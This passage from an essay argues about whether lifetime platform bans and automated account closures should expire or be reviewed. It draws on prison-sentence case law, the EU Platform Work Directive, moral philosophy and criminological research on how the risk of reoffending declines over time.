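The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that it allows only a human to decide to suspend or close a worker's account. It does not have Article 22's exceptions for contracts and consent. The rule also protects people who are genuinely self-employed, so drivers do not first have to prove that they are employees.

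The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that, on the day of the deadline for national laws, the European Commission emphasised workers' right to contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

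These are strong protections against mistakes, provided the human decision is more than the symbolic act the Amsterdam court described. But the directive does not require a company to reconsider or end a justified closure after some years. A courier who once broke the rules by sharing an account with a friend could receive a prompt human decision, full reasons and a careful review, and still never work for that company again.

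Most workers do not have these rights yet. A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska's (2026) EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law.

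Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but that does not restore a deactivated driver's account. Meanwhile, a driver in Berlin can still use Article 22 to challenge an account closure that software decided alone.

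## The argument that penalties must leave room for reform

The gaming service that banned a 16-year-old for threats made no mistake, so an appeal cannot help him. If the service owes him another chance at 26, it owes it for some other reason. The usual argument has four premises:

1. People can change in ways that matter to the penalty.
2. What a person is likely to do now is at least part of what justifies the penalty.
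3. A penalty with no end and no review outlives that justification.
4. Whoever controls access to important goods owes people a way to show that they have changed.

If all four premises hold, anyone who controls such access should let penalties expire or review them. The first is a factual claim, which criminologists have tested by following offenders for years. The other three depend more on moral reasoning.

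Two of the premises need tightening. Suppose a service bans someone partly because he deserves it and partly because he is dangerous. If the danger passes, he may still deserve the ban, and that may be reason enough to keep it. The argument therefore works only where the remaining reasons would not justify the penalty on their own. The third premise is also too strong, because a ban on someone who never changes may stay justified for life. A safer version is that a penalty with no end and no review outlasts its justification for anyone who does change, and that nobody will notice when this happens.

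### What courts have held about prisoners

The principle that punishment should leave room for reform is well established in prison law. Article 10(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, requires prison systems to treat prisoners with "the essential aim" of "their reformation and social rehabilitation". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in 1992 that no prison system should be only retributory. The article sets out the purpose of prisons but does not guarantee any prisoner a release date.

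The leading European case on release is *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Three men serving whole life orders for murder argued that their sentences broke Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids inhuman or degrading punishment. The government could release such prisoners on compassionate grounds, but its published policy limited this to the terminally ill or physically incapacitated.

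The Court found a violation by sixteen votes to one. It held that a life sentence is lawful only if the prisoner has a prospect of release and the possibility of a review. In that review, the authorities must consider whether the prisoner has changed so much that no legitimate ground for detention remains. Prisoners are also entitled to know from the start what they must do to be considered for release, and when they will get a review or can ask for one. The Court left the timing to each state, but noted clear international support for a first review within 25 years.

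The ruling did not free anyone, and the applicants had not argued that their own detention had lost its purpose. The Court said that states may hold life prisoners for as long as they remain dangerous. One of the three applicants, Douglas Vinter, had murdered a work colleague and later his wife, according to a European Court of Human Rights press release (2013). When the Court revisited the subject in *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), 56 people were serving whole life orders, and the government had released none since *Vinter*. The Court nevertheless accepted that English judges had by then clarified the law enough to satisfy Article 3.

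The phrase "the right to hope", now a common name for the rule, comes from Judge Ann Power-Forde's concurring opinion in *Vinter*. She wrote that people who commit terrible acts keep their humanity and "the capacity to change", and that denying them all hope of atoning would be degrading. According to Bianet's *Council of Europe urges Turkey to ensure right to hope*, the committee that supervises the Court's judgments assessed Turkey's compliance with this right in September 2025.

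The European Court of Human Rights still applies the rule strictly. In *Éberling and Others v. Hungary* (2026), it found that a guaranteed review after 40 years came too late. In August 2026, it ruled on the life sentence of Osman Kavala, a Turkish human rights defender. Bianet's *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber’s judgment in Kavala* reports that a life sentence without release or review violates Article 3 from the day a court imposes it. The Court also found Kavala's trial unfair and ordered his release, so he did not have to show that he had reformed.

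American law protects a much smaller group. In *Graham v. Florida*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2010) heard the case of Terrance Graham, who took part in an armed burglary at 16 and received life without parole after a judge found that he had broken the terms of his probation. The judge told him "there is nothing that we can do for you". The Court held that the Constitution forbids life without parole for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime and did not commit homicide. The state need not guarantee release, but it must offer "some meaningful opportunity to obtain release based on demonstrated maturity and rehabilitation".

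The Court also held that a state may not decide at the outset that such a person will never be fit to return to society. Even if Graham's later behaviour in prison had confirmed the judge's view, the sentence would still have been disproportionate, because the judge had formed that view at sentencing. The Court therefore objected both to the risk of a wrong prediction and to denying Graham the chance to prove the judge wrong. Two years later, in *Miller v. Alabama*, the Court barred mandatory life without parole for juveniles who had killed, although judges can still choose that sentence in individual cases.

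### Does desert fade with time?

Companies often justify bans by pointing to future harm, as YouTube does with returning creators and Facebook did with Trump. A company that gives this reason accepts that the penalty depends at least partly on present risk.

Someone who thinks a ban is a deserved punishment can reject that. The British government did so in *Vinter*, arguing that a whole life order punishes an exceptionally grave crime, whose gravity "remained constant over time". This is hard to deny, since nothing the gamer does at 26 makes the threats he sent at 16 less frightening to the people who received them.

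But even if the penalty someone deserves doesn't change over time, that penalty can end. Someone who deserved a month's suspension ten years ago still deserves only that month, and has already served it. To defend a permanent ban solely as a deserved penalty, a company has to show that the person deserves exclusion for life, not just that the wrong is as bad as ever.

Lifetime penalties also punish younger people more harshly than older people who deserve the same punishment. The Supreme Court observed in *Graham* that a 16-year-old and a 75-year-old who both receive life without parole "receive the same punishment in name only". Likewise, a lifetime ban could last 65 years for a teenager and ten for a pensioner who posted the same thing.

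The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagining a 90-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Parfit suggested that the man may no longer deserve punishment, because so few psychological connections remain between him and his younger self. If that is right, a person can come to deserve less punishment over time. However, the same reasoning could excuse someone who has simply forgotten what he did, or whose character has changed for the worse. The simpler reply, that a deserved penalty can end, avoids this problem.

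German law shows that a court can give weight to the gravity of a crime without letting it permanently decide how long someone stays in prison. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of an 86-year-old man who had served 20 years for sending 50 people to the gas chambers. It accepted that the gravity of a crime could justify a longer sentence, and that some people might serve a life sentence in full. But it required any later review to give more weight than before to his personality, age and prison record.

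The desert objection still holds for acts so serious that the person deserves permanent exclusion, but software is poorly suited to identifying those acts. The Supreme Court tied retribution to the offender's personal culpability, whereas a classifier scores the post without measuring whether its author was 14, drunk, provoked or copying a friend. To justify a ban by desert alone, a company would need a person to look into those circumstances.

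### Bans as protection

A company may reply that its bans exist to protect other users, not to punish anyone. In that case, principles about fair punishment don't apply, just as they don't apply when a health authority quarantines someone who has done nothing wrong.

But quarantine ends when the person is no longer infectious. The case for a purely protective ban depends entirely on present risk, so a company that defends its bans this way has accepted the strongest form of the premise about risk. It also becomes harder for the company to explain why it never checks whether the people it has banned still pose a risk.

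The objection affects how much evidence a company needs. A court should be sure of guilt before it punishes, but a service that protects children may reasonably act on a strong suspicion. It may also reasonably keep out someone whose risk has probably fallen, if readmitting them by mistake would be terrible and no available evidence could rule out that mistake. The case for permanent exclusion rests largely on situations like this, on deterrence and on the safety of victims.

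Treating a ban purely as protection also has a moral drawback. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted the way people resent, blame and forgive one another with an "objective" attitude that treats someone as a thing to manage. A user who accepts blame can apologise and try to do better, but has nobody to answer to if the service regards them only as a hazard.

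### Reasons that run out

*Vinter*'s reasoning about time is its most useful part for other kinds of penalty. The European Court of Human Rights began from the principle that every detention needs a legitimate ground, such as punishment, deterrence, public protection or rehabilitation. The balance between these grounds can shift during a long sentence, and the authorities can only find out whether it has by reviewing the sentence. This reasoning doesn't depend on the penalty being imprisonment. A marketplace that bans a seller to protect buyers also has a reason that may later disappear.

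Judge Stéphane Pisani criticised the rule in his dissent in *Éberling*. He called hope a "not very legal" notion and objected that the Court condemns states over hopes that may never come true, since nobody knows at sentencing whether a prisoner will reform. He also thought it circular to argue that permanent imprisonment violates dignity because dignity forbids permanent imprisonment. He pointed out that the Court had accepted a 26-year wait for review in France but not in Hungary.

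Pisani is right that a bare appeal to dignity explains little, and that any particular number of years is partly arbitrary. But the argument about shifting reasons doesn't depend on dignity, an exact number of years, or the assumption that a given prisoner will change. Judge Paul Mahoney answered the point about timing in his concurring opinion in *Vinter*. A prisoner can challenge a grossly excessive sentence on the first day, without waiting until the fair part is over. Mahoney treated a missing review in the same way, as a defect in the sentence itself.

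There is also a practical reason to settle the matter early. The Court thought it would be capricious to expect prisoners to work towards rehabilitation without knowing whether anyone would ever consider it. A banned driver deciding whether to pay for a safety course is in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

The premise is weaker when a ban does little harm and reviews are expensive. Scheduling reviews for accounts created by scripts would be wasteful, since a script cannot reform.

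### What a private service owes

None of this yet obliges a company to do anything. A woman who runs a forum for 200 model railway enthusiasts may ban a man for life because the other members can't stand him. She doesn't owe him a hearing in five years, even if he has become pleasant by then. People value choosing who they spend time with, and a forum that had to readmit everyone couldn't offer its members that choice.

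The best reply is that this freedom weakens as a service gains control over things people need. The man can find another forum or start one. A driver banned by the town's main ride-hailing company may be unable to earn a living, and someone on a watchlist shared by most local shops may have trouble buying food. The limits on exclusion should depend on how much the person loses and whether they can get it elsewhere, not on whether the owner is a government. EU law already goes some way towards this by requiring platforms to enforce their terms proportionately.

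Legally, though, the private-service objection still holds almost entirely. The European Convention binds states, so a banned user cannot cite *Vinter* against Meta. A government might have to regulate companies to protect people's rights, but the Court has not specified what users could demand. According to Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court's work, a 2025 ruling on state pressure against platforms "failed to clarify users’ procedural rights". The fourth premise is therefore mainly a moral claim, with support from some legislation.

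*Vinter* and *Graham* also concern prison, which takes away almost every freedom a person has. The Court's reasoning about dignity depends on that severity. It relied on a German ruling that the state cannot take away a person's freedom for good without giving them some chance to regain it. That reasoning does not extend to the loss of an Instagram account. The reasoning about shifting grounds still applies, but a milder penalty justifies a simpler remedy, such as an automatic end date or a short form every few years.

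Prisons also have more evidence to review than platforms do. Staff can watch a prisoner for decades and record how he behaves, what he studies and whom he fights with. A platform normally has no information about what a user does after it bans him. If it copied the prison review without collecting such evidence, the reviewer's file would end on the day of the ban.

The prison cases still help show what counts as a real opportunity. The German court required "a concrete and realistically attainable chance" of freedom, and in 2010 it refused to extradite a man to Turkey because the president there could release him only for chronic illness, disability or old age. Namibia's Supreme Court warned that if release depended on the whims of officials, hope would be "too faint and much too unpredictable". An account page that sometimes offers another review, without explaining when or why, would fail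 both tests.

### Judging a person by statistics

A risk score raises another worry because it judges a person by what other people did. When a company scores a driver as a fraud risk, it estimates how often past drivers with similar trips cheated. The driver may feel that the company has decided what he will do before he has done it.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, try to turn this complaint into a workable right. Every rule that software learns from data fits some people badly, and nobody can identify all of them in advance. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume the rule fits a particular person. The greater the possible harm, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the person is not an exception.

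They ask decision-makers to consider three things:

- **Individualisation** is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account.
- **Uncertainty** is how unsure the prediction remains. More information can remove some of it, but not all.
- **Harm** is what the decision could do to the person.

The point about uncertainty matters most to this argument. Cen and Raghavan discuss a college that predicts how well applicants will do. An applicant may resemble earlier students in every recorded way and still do better, because she can make her own choices. Tutoring, friends or a part-time job could also affect her results after she enrolls. A rule that ignored this would hold her "responsible for the performance of previous students". They also imagine someone deciding whether to confine a newborn for life based on a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a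 rule that used every fact available at birth could not justify confining the child.

A person can invoke this right without proving that the software made a mistake. A defendant jailed until trial never gets the chance to prove that he would have come to court. Similarly, a banned user can't show that he would have behaved well on a service he couldn't use.

Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual judgements rest on generalisations, as statistical predictions do. A manager who interviews a driver and decides that he seems honest relies on how other honest people have seemed. If all prediction works this way, replacing software with a manager doesn't restore the driver's agency, and may make the generalisation cruder.

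In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to how they have shaped their lives through their own choices, and respecting their capacity to choose differently from what others might expect. This is compatible with using statistics. For example, judging a driver by a score that counts his last two years of careful driving may respect his choices better than relying on a manager's hunch.

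By this standard, the worst case is a *fixed prediction*, a model output that the person can do nothing to change. Suppose a score uses only a man's age at his first arrest and the number of arrests before he turned 20. When he is 45, it still reflects nothing he has chosen to do since his teens. If a company used it to exclude him for life, he could reasonably complain that his choices no longer counted, even if the score were fairly accurate across thousands of people.

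Cen and Raghavan's right does not by itself require every penalty to end. A company could examine someone carefully, conclude that he is no exception and ban him for life. But banning someone for life relies on a prediction about the next 40 or 50 years, which is far less certain than one about the next six months, so their approach would demand much more evidence for a lifetime ban. It is less helpful when there isn't enough evidence. If a decision-maker is too uncertain, they advise choosing the less harmful option, but keeping someone out and letting them back in can each harm somebody.

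### Forgiving and forgetting

Most philosophers use "forgiveness" for something more personal than giving a second chance, though people often call that forgiveness too. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy treats forgiveness as overcoming resentment for a moral reason, such as the wrongdoer's repentance, and warns that people who forgive too readily may lack self-respect. Charles Griswold's *Forgiveness* (2007) requires the wrongdoer to take responsibility, reject what they did, express regret and commit to changing. Others, including Eve Garrard and David McNaughton, defend forgiving people who have not repented.

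On most of these views, only the person who was wronged can forgive. Instagram can't forgive a man on behalf of the journalist he targeted. It can only decide whether to let him use Instagram, and she may still resent him and block his account. This answers the common objection that ending bans forces victims to forgive. It also means an apology to the company has limited moral value, since the company isn't the main victim.

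Forgetting, by contrast, does not require anyone to decide that the person deserves it. Jean-François Blanchette and Deborah Johnson argued in *Data Retention and the Panoptic Society* (2002) that computer systems were ending a kind of social forgetfulness that had allowed people to start again. Lawmakers had deliberately limited how long the past could count in bankruptcy law, juvenile crime records and credit reports, and Blanchette and Johnson defended these limits as good for society as well as for the individual. Bankruptcy law, for example, can encourage people to take business risks, because a failure need not ruin them for life.

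Viktor Mayer-Schönberger developed a similar idea in *Delete* (2009). For most of history, he argued, people forgot by default and had to make an effort to remember, but cheap digital storage has reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who tried to cross the US border in 2006. A guard searched for his name online and found an article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. The United States barred him from entering. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set an expiry date when they save information, after which the computer would delete it.

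A penalty with an expiry date ends whether or not the person has changed, so it can remove a warning that other people still need. Its main advantage is that it also helps people who have changed but cannot prove it, and it spares everyone an inquiry into their character. Expiry fits Blanchette and Johnson's idea of a fresh start. Griswold's conditions for forgiveness reflect the idea that people should earn their way back, which suits a review.

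### Two people with the same file

Suppose an online marketplace banned Lena at 24 for selling counterfeit handbags. She was ashamed and never did it again. For the past ten years she has repaired furniture for neighbours who pay in cash, so she has no employer, online reviews or certificates. When she asks to return, the reviewer sees the old listings and a sincere letter, but a fraudster could have written the same letter.

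The same marketplace banned Marcus for sending threats to women who turned down his offers. He still thinks the women deserved the threats, and he would send them again. But the ban has kept him from messaging anyone on the service for ten years, so his record since then is as clean as Lena's.

Lena's and Marcus's files are the same apart from the original offence, so even a careful reviewer cannot tell from them who has changed. Both return if bans expire after ten years, and both stay out if the reviewer requires proof of reform. Under the argument's fourth premise, the marketplace owes Lena a way to show that she has changed, and a review she is certain to fail does not give her one.

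Some people will feel that Marcus has cheated by simply waiting, but that depends on what the ban was for. If it was a ten-year punishment, he has served it, just as a student can serve a three-day suspension without feeling remorse. If it was meant to protect women, the ten years matter only if they made him less likely to threaten someone.

The marketplace can still treat Lena and Marcus differently, because it knows what each of them did. If it wrongly trusts Lena, a buyer receives a fake handbag and needs a refund, whereas the same mistake with Marcus means a woman receives a threat. It could reasonably let bans for minor fraud expire while requiring evidence of change after threats of violence. It could also let Lena sell a few cheap items and hold each payment until the buyer is satisfied, which would give her a chance to produce the evidence she lacks. The marketplace would learn less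 from a similar trial with Marcus, who could behave well for as long as he knew someone was reading his messages.

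## How the risk of reoffending falls with time

The argument for letting penalties expire starts from the factual premise that people can change in ways that matter to a penalty. Police and court records, which can cover decades of a person's life, show that the longer someone goes without a new arrest, the less likely another becomes, though the reason is less clear from these records.

### Hazard rates

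A *hazard rate* is the chance of a new arrest in a given period among people who have had none so far. If 800 people have gone three years without a new arrest, and 40 of them have one in the fourth year, the hazard rate for that year is 5%. An employer looking at a ten-year-old record needs this kind of figure because the applicant has already gone ten years without a new arrest.

A group's hazard can fall because its members change, or because the people most likely to reoffend have already done so and left the count. Two invented towns show the difference. In Ashford, police arrest 1,000 people for the first time. Of these, 400 are persistent offenders with a 50% chance of a new arrest each year, the other 600 have a 2% chance, and these chances never change.

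| Year | Persistent offenders with no new arrest yet | Others with no new arrest yet | New arrests that year | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 212 | 21% |
| 2 | 200 | 588 | 112 | 14% |
| 3 | 100 | 576 | 62 | 9% |
| 4 | 50 | 564 | 36 | 6% |
| 5 | 25 | 553 | 24 | 4% |

Ashford's hazard falls by four-fifths even though nobody has reformed. By year five, most of the people who have not yet reoffended were never likely to, and the 25 remaining persistent offenders are as likely to reoffend as they were at the start. Statisticians call this a selection or compositional effect.

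In Barton, all 1,000 people start with the same 21% chance of a new arrest in the first year. As they grow up, find work or settle down, each person's chance falls to 14%, then 9%, 6% and 4%. Barton's arrest figures match Ashford's exactly, but in Barton all the people still in the count have changed.

The risk of reoffending in year five is 4% in both towns, so an employer who meets an applicant then can treat the towns alike. However, only Barton supports the claim that people reform. A falling risk of reoffending is good evidence that old records lose their predictive value, but weak evidence that individuals reform.

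### When an old record stops predicting

Employers have often chosen cut-offs for old convictions by intuition. In 2009, for example, certain convictions barred American port workers from a security credential for seven years, and the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura knew of no data behind that number. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), they set out to estimate such cut-offs from arrest records. They obtained the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980 and checked for new arrests over the next 27 years, excluding those for drunk driving.

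They defined two "redemption" points. *T\** is the number of years after which the person's risk of arrest has fallen to that of the general population of the same age. *T\*\** is the number of years after which it comes close enough to the risk of people of the same age who have never been arrested. These are their estimates of T\*, in years:

| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
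| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People who started younger took longer to reach the benchmark, and robbery took longest at every age.

T\* is an easier standard than it sounds, because the general population includes people who regularly commit crimes. Blumstein and Nakamura measured the population's risk by dividing all arrests at a given age by the number of people of that age, so someone with four arrests in a year counts four times. At T\*, the risk of a new arrest was still around 10% a year, compared with below 3% for people with no earlier arrest.

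T\*\* uses the stricter comparison, but it requires a judgement about how close is close enough, because even after 20 years the risk of arrest for people with a record did not quite reach the lower risk for people never arrested. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore let the employer choose how much extra risk to accept. If an employer accepts a yearly risk up to five percentage points higher, someone first arrested at 18 reaches T\*\* after 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent one. A five-point margin is generous when the comparison group's risk is under 3%, since the applicant could still be more than twice as likely to be arrested. With smaller margins, T\*\* could be as long as 25 years.

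These estimates are also deliberately cautious. Blumstein and Nakamura required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the best estimate, to fall within the tolerance. Using the best estimate would have shortened the wait for violent crime from 8.0 years to 7.0.

Gaps in the data could bias the estimates in either direction. New York's files missed arrests in other states, so some people who appeared to have no new arrests did have them, and the true waiting times are probably longer. The files also left out people whose only arrests had been sealed, which may have made the remaining group look riskier. The full sample was very large, but some groups in the table were small. For example, only 169 people had a first arrest for aggravated assault at age 20.

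Other studies also find that the gap narrows. *Megan Kurlychek*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of a criminologist who studied the question earlier, reports that the risks of people with and without a record become similar after six or seven years but do not match. *When do Ex-Offenders Become Like Non-Offenders?* repeated that work in England and Wales and found that the risk for people whose only record was a juvenile finding of guilt, or a conviction between the ages of 17 and 20, converged with that of non-offenders at around age 30.

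### Which offences take longer

To check whether New York in 1980 was unusual, Blumstein and Nakamura (2012), in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, added New Yorkers first arrested in 1985 and 1990, and people arrested in Florida and Illinois in 1980. They measured how long it took for the yearly risk of a new arrest to fall below 10%, and then below 3%, which is close to the risk for people with no record. The ranges below cover people who were 19 or 20 at their first arrest and were convicted:

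| First arrest | Years until risk is below 10% | Years until risk is below 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crime | 4 to 7 | 11 to 15 |
| Drug crime | 4 | 8 to 14 |
| Property crime | 3 to 4 | 8 to 11 |

The estimates were longest for violent crime. The range for drugs is wide because Florida's estimate was under eight years and Illinois's was over 14. Blumstein and Nakamura's own summary gives 10 to 14 years, which leaves Florida out. The hazards differed most in the first few years and then converged, so the estimates seem to apply beyond one state and one year. But everyone studied was first arrested by 1990, and policing and crime have changed since.

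The type of first offence also helps predict the type of the next one. Among the New Yorkers arrested again within five years, 36% of those first arrested for a violent crime were arrested for violence the second time, compared with 19% of those first arrested for a property crime. The marketplace in the earlier example would therefore have some basis for treating Marcus, who sent threats, differently from Lena, who sold counterfeit handbags. The link between first and second offence weakens as time passes.

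A long criminal history slows the decline much more. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011), in *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, followed people convicted in the Netherlands and compared their risk with that of people who had no conviction. Young first-time offenders reached the same level after about ten crime-free years, and older offenders reached it considerably sooner. People with extensive records took more than 20 years or never reached it. A single expiry period for everyone would be too long for many first offenders and too short for some persistent ones.

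The risk of a new arrest also falls with time for people convicted of sexual offences, which are often treated as an exception. Rydberg and colleagues (2025), in *Describing the Hazard of Recidivism Among Individuals Convicted of Sex-Related Offenses*, followed 23,621 people in Michigan for an average of 10.5 years. Within 15 years, 19% had gone back to prison or received a new probation sentence, including for breaking the terms of their release. New sexual offences were rare. The risk was highest in the first year and then gradually fell.

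An older analysis by R. Karl Hanson and colleagues, which combined 20 samples of people with sexual offences, puts a number on the decline. As Scurich and John (2025), in *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure of Sexual* *Recidivism*, report, each offence-free year reduced the odds of a new sexual offence by about 12%. At that rate, the odds after ten years are about 27% of what they were at the start. Hanson's team concluded that after 10 to 15 years, most of these people were no more likely to commit a sexual crime than people convicted only of other crimes. *Long-Term Recidivism Studies Show That Desistance Is the Norm*, a review article, likewise finds similar effects of time for sexual and other offences. (Desistance is the lasting end of offending.)

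### Offences that never reach the police

All these studies count arrests, charges or convictions, so they miss offences that nobody reports or that the police can't prove. Scurich and John argue that this matters especially for sexual crimes. They cite a study of 189 men held in Wisconsin as sexually violent predators, which compared official records with what the men disclosed in surveys and polygraph sessions. Among the people they victimised before their first arrest for a sexual offence, only 22.6% had cases that led to an arrest or other formal sanction. Among those victimised after the men's release, the share was 36.2%. These men were an exceptionally high-risk group, so the percentages may not apply to other offenders.

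Undetected offences make the risk of reoffending look lower than it is, but they do not by themselves make it appear to fall over time. If police catch a third of offences every year, the arrest hazard will still fall when offending falls. The decline would be misleading if people got better at avoiding arrest, or if careless offenders were arrested early and dropped out of the count, leaving the more skilled ones. Arrest records cannot rule out either possibility, so ten years without an arrest is weaker evidence of safety for crimes that victims rarely report than it is for burglary.

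### Estimating risk on the day of the check

Background checks often happen years after a conviction, but many risk estimates, including those from scoring tools used in prisons and courts, describe the person at the time of conviction or release from prison. In *Providing Another Chance*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) propose a *reset principle*, under which any tool used for a background check should estimate risk as of the day of the check, using the years since the conviction as part of the evidence.

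Their method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here "survival" means going without a new conviction, so the survival function gives the share of people who still have none after each length of time. The hazard determines how fast that share shrinks.

Ashford, using arrests rather than convictions, shows how much a person's estimated risk can change when it is recalculated after years without an arrest. Of the 1,000 people arrested, 554 are not arrested again in the first five years, so on the day of the first arrest the average person has a 45% chance of a new one within five years. About 490 of those 554 also go the next five years without an arrest, so someone who has already gone five years without one has only a 12% chance of an arrest in the following five. A company that kept using the original 45% would overstate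 that person's risk almost fourfold.

RAND built its model from the conviction records of more than a million people in North Carolina. The researchers first used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which multiplies together the shares of people who go through each successive period without a new conviction. It can include people observed for different lengths of time, so someone convicted six years before the data end contributes six years of information. The researchers then used machine learning to produce separate survival curves for people with different criminal histories.

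Most people with a conviction in the data never had another. This is consistent with the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' finding that most people released from prison in a given year are convicted again, because the two findings cover different groups. Yearly release cohorts leave out people who were convicted but never imprisoned, and they overrepresent people who keep going back. A man who goes to prison five times in ten years can appear in five cohorts, while someone who goes once appears in one.

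RAND also found that after enough time without a conviction, even the people who began with the highest risk came to resemble those who began with the lowest. RAND compared people with convictions to one another, while the Dutch study compared them to people with none, so this finding doesn't contradict the less hopeful Dutch result for people with long records. A person's risk can fall to the level of other former offenders and still be higher than that of someone who has never offended.

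RAND's summary, *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), sets five conditions for a model of this kind:

- It should cover the right population, which means people with criminal histories who are not currently in prison.
- It should use convictions, not arrests.
- It needs at least ten years of data.
- Its estimates should match the real rate of reconviction, so that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk are in fact convicted again.
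- Researchers should test it on people whose records they did not use to build it.

The North Carolina model fitted the data well, but that does not show whether such a tool would be fair. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will collect more convictions for the same behaviour, and the model will rate them as riskier. Time may reduce this problem a little. Blumstein and Nakamura found in a 2012 study that the gap in rearrest risk between Black and white people narrowed the longer both went without a new arrest. Even with an accurate and fair model, the employer would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable for a particular job.

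The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* raises a privacy problem. To show that somebody has gone ten years without a conviction, an organisation needs access to ten years of that person's record. The paper also repeats RAND's warning that a model that works in one setting may fail in another. A model of convictions in North Carolina should not be used to decide when a banned seller is safe to readmit.

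### Do individuals change?

In *Long-term crime desistance and recidivism patterns* (2017), Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame tested whether real data look more like Ashford or Barton. They fitted several statistical models to 18 years of records on people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey. The best fit came from a model in which the risk of reoffending rises to a turning point and then declines for a long time, but a simpler model with two groups fitted almost as well, and fitted the later years better. They concluded that the gradual decline came from the changing make-up of the group, not from falling risk in each individual.

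This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a falling hazard as proof of reform, but it doesn't show that people never change. Kurlychek and colleagues also found that some people had already stopped offending when the follow-up began. Those people may have changed suddenly before then, and a model that begins at conviction would place them in the low-risk group. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that high-risk people reoffend quickly, and that staying out of trouble then strengthens the commitment of those who remain.

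Better evidence comes from comparing similar people who received different opportunities. New York State checks the criminal records of people provisionally hired for certain health-care jobs, and under one guideline it considers whether ten years have passed since their last conviction. *Evaluating the Impact of Old Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines on Subsequent Employment* (2016) used that guideline to compare otherwise similar applicants, and argues it is plausible that the remaining differences in who was cleared were effectively random. If so, the clearance itself caused the later differences between the groups.

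People cleared because of the guideline were more likely to have jobs and earned more. On average, clearance did not affect whether they reoffended, perhaps because people ten years past a conviction were already at low risk. Men who were cleared, however, had fewer later arrests. The study attributes this to something more complex than the time since their last arrest.

*A New Look at the Employment and Recidivism Relationship Through the Lens of a Criminal Background Check* (2017), which looks more broadly at clearance under New York's background checks, estimates that being cleared to work reduced the chance of an arrest over the next three years by 4.2 percentage points. The reduction was 8.4 points for men and 2.4 for women, but the figure for women was too small to distinguish from chance. These estimates apply to applicants who could have been either cleared or denied, so they do not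 show what would happen if the state cleared everybody.

Selection can't easily explain this result, because the comparison is between similar people. Some men behaved differently because they were allowed to work, so their risk was not fixed. An exclusion can therefore help to produce the reoffending that seems to justify it. A ban from a ride-hailing app might have a similar effect on a driver with no other income, but losing an Instagram account is much less likely to do so.

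### Is time since the last offence too blunt?

A fixed waiting period may be a poor way to judge the risk of reoffending, even if that risk falls with time. DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues (2017), in *Redeemed Compared to Whom?*, examined 139,697 people with and without criminal records who were hired for entry-level jobs in long-term health care. They object to the comparison behind rules such as "ten years since the last conviction".

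They imagine two applicants who have each gone ten years without an arrest. One was convicted at 20 and is now 30, and the other was convicted at 30 and is now 40. Research usually compares each applicant with people of the same age who have no record. Since 40-year-olds get arrested less often than 30-year-olds, the older applicant has to meet a stricter standard, and it is hard to see why an employer would want that.

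An employer may hire 25-year-olds with no record, who are a higher risk than 30-year-olds with no record. It could therefore turn away a 30-year-old with an old conviction and hire a 25-year-old who is more likely to be arrested. DeWitt and colleagues found that the risks of people with and without records overlapped so much that many employees without records would have failed the existing standards.

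They suggest applying one risk threshold to everybody, set at a level that most people without a record can meet. In their data, such standards cleared a sizeable minority of people with a record without exposing employers to more risk than they already accepted from other staff. They have not shown that this would hold outside health care.

An online service could use the same reasoning to help decide whom to readmit. It lets strangers open accounts every day, and some of them will break its rules. If it demands near-certainty that a returning user will follow the rules, but doesn't demand this of new users, it holds the returning user to a standard that many of its current users would fail. However, applying the same risk threshold to everyone requires an estimate of each person's risk, which a ban with a fixed expiry date does not.

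### Time under a ban

Criminologists count time as clean only when a person is free to offend. Blumstein and Nakamura note that someone in prison is not at risk of a new arrest in the ordinary way, so the count should start on release. RAND likewise limits its model to people who are not incarcerated.

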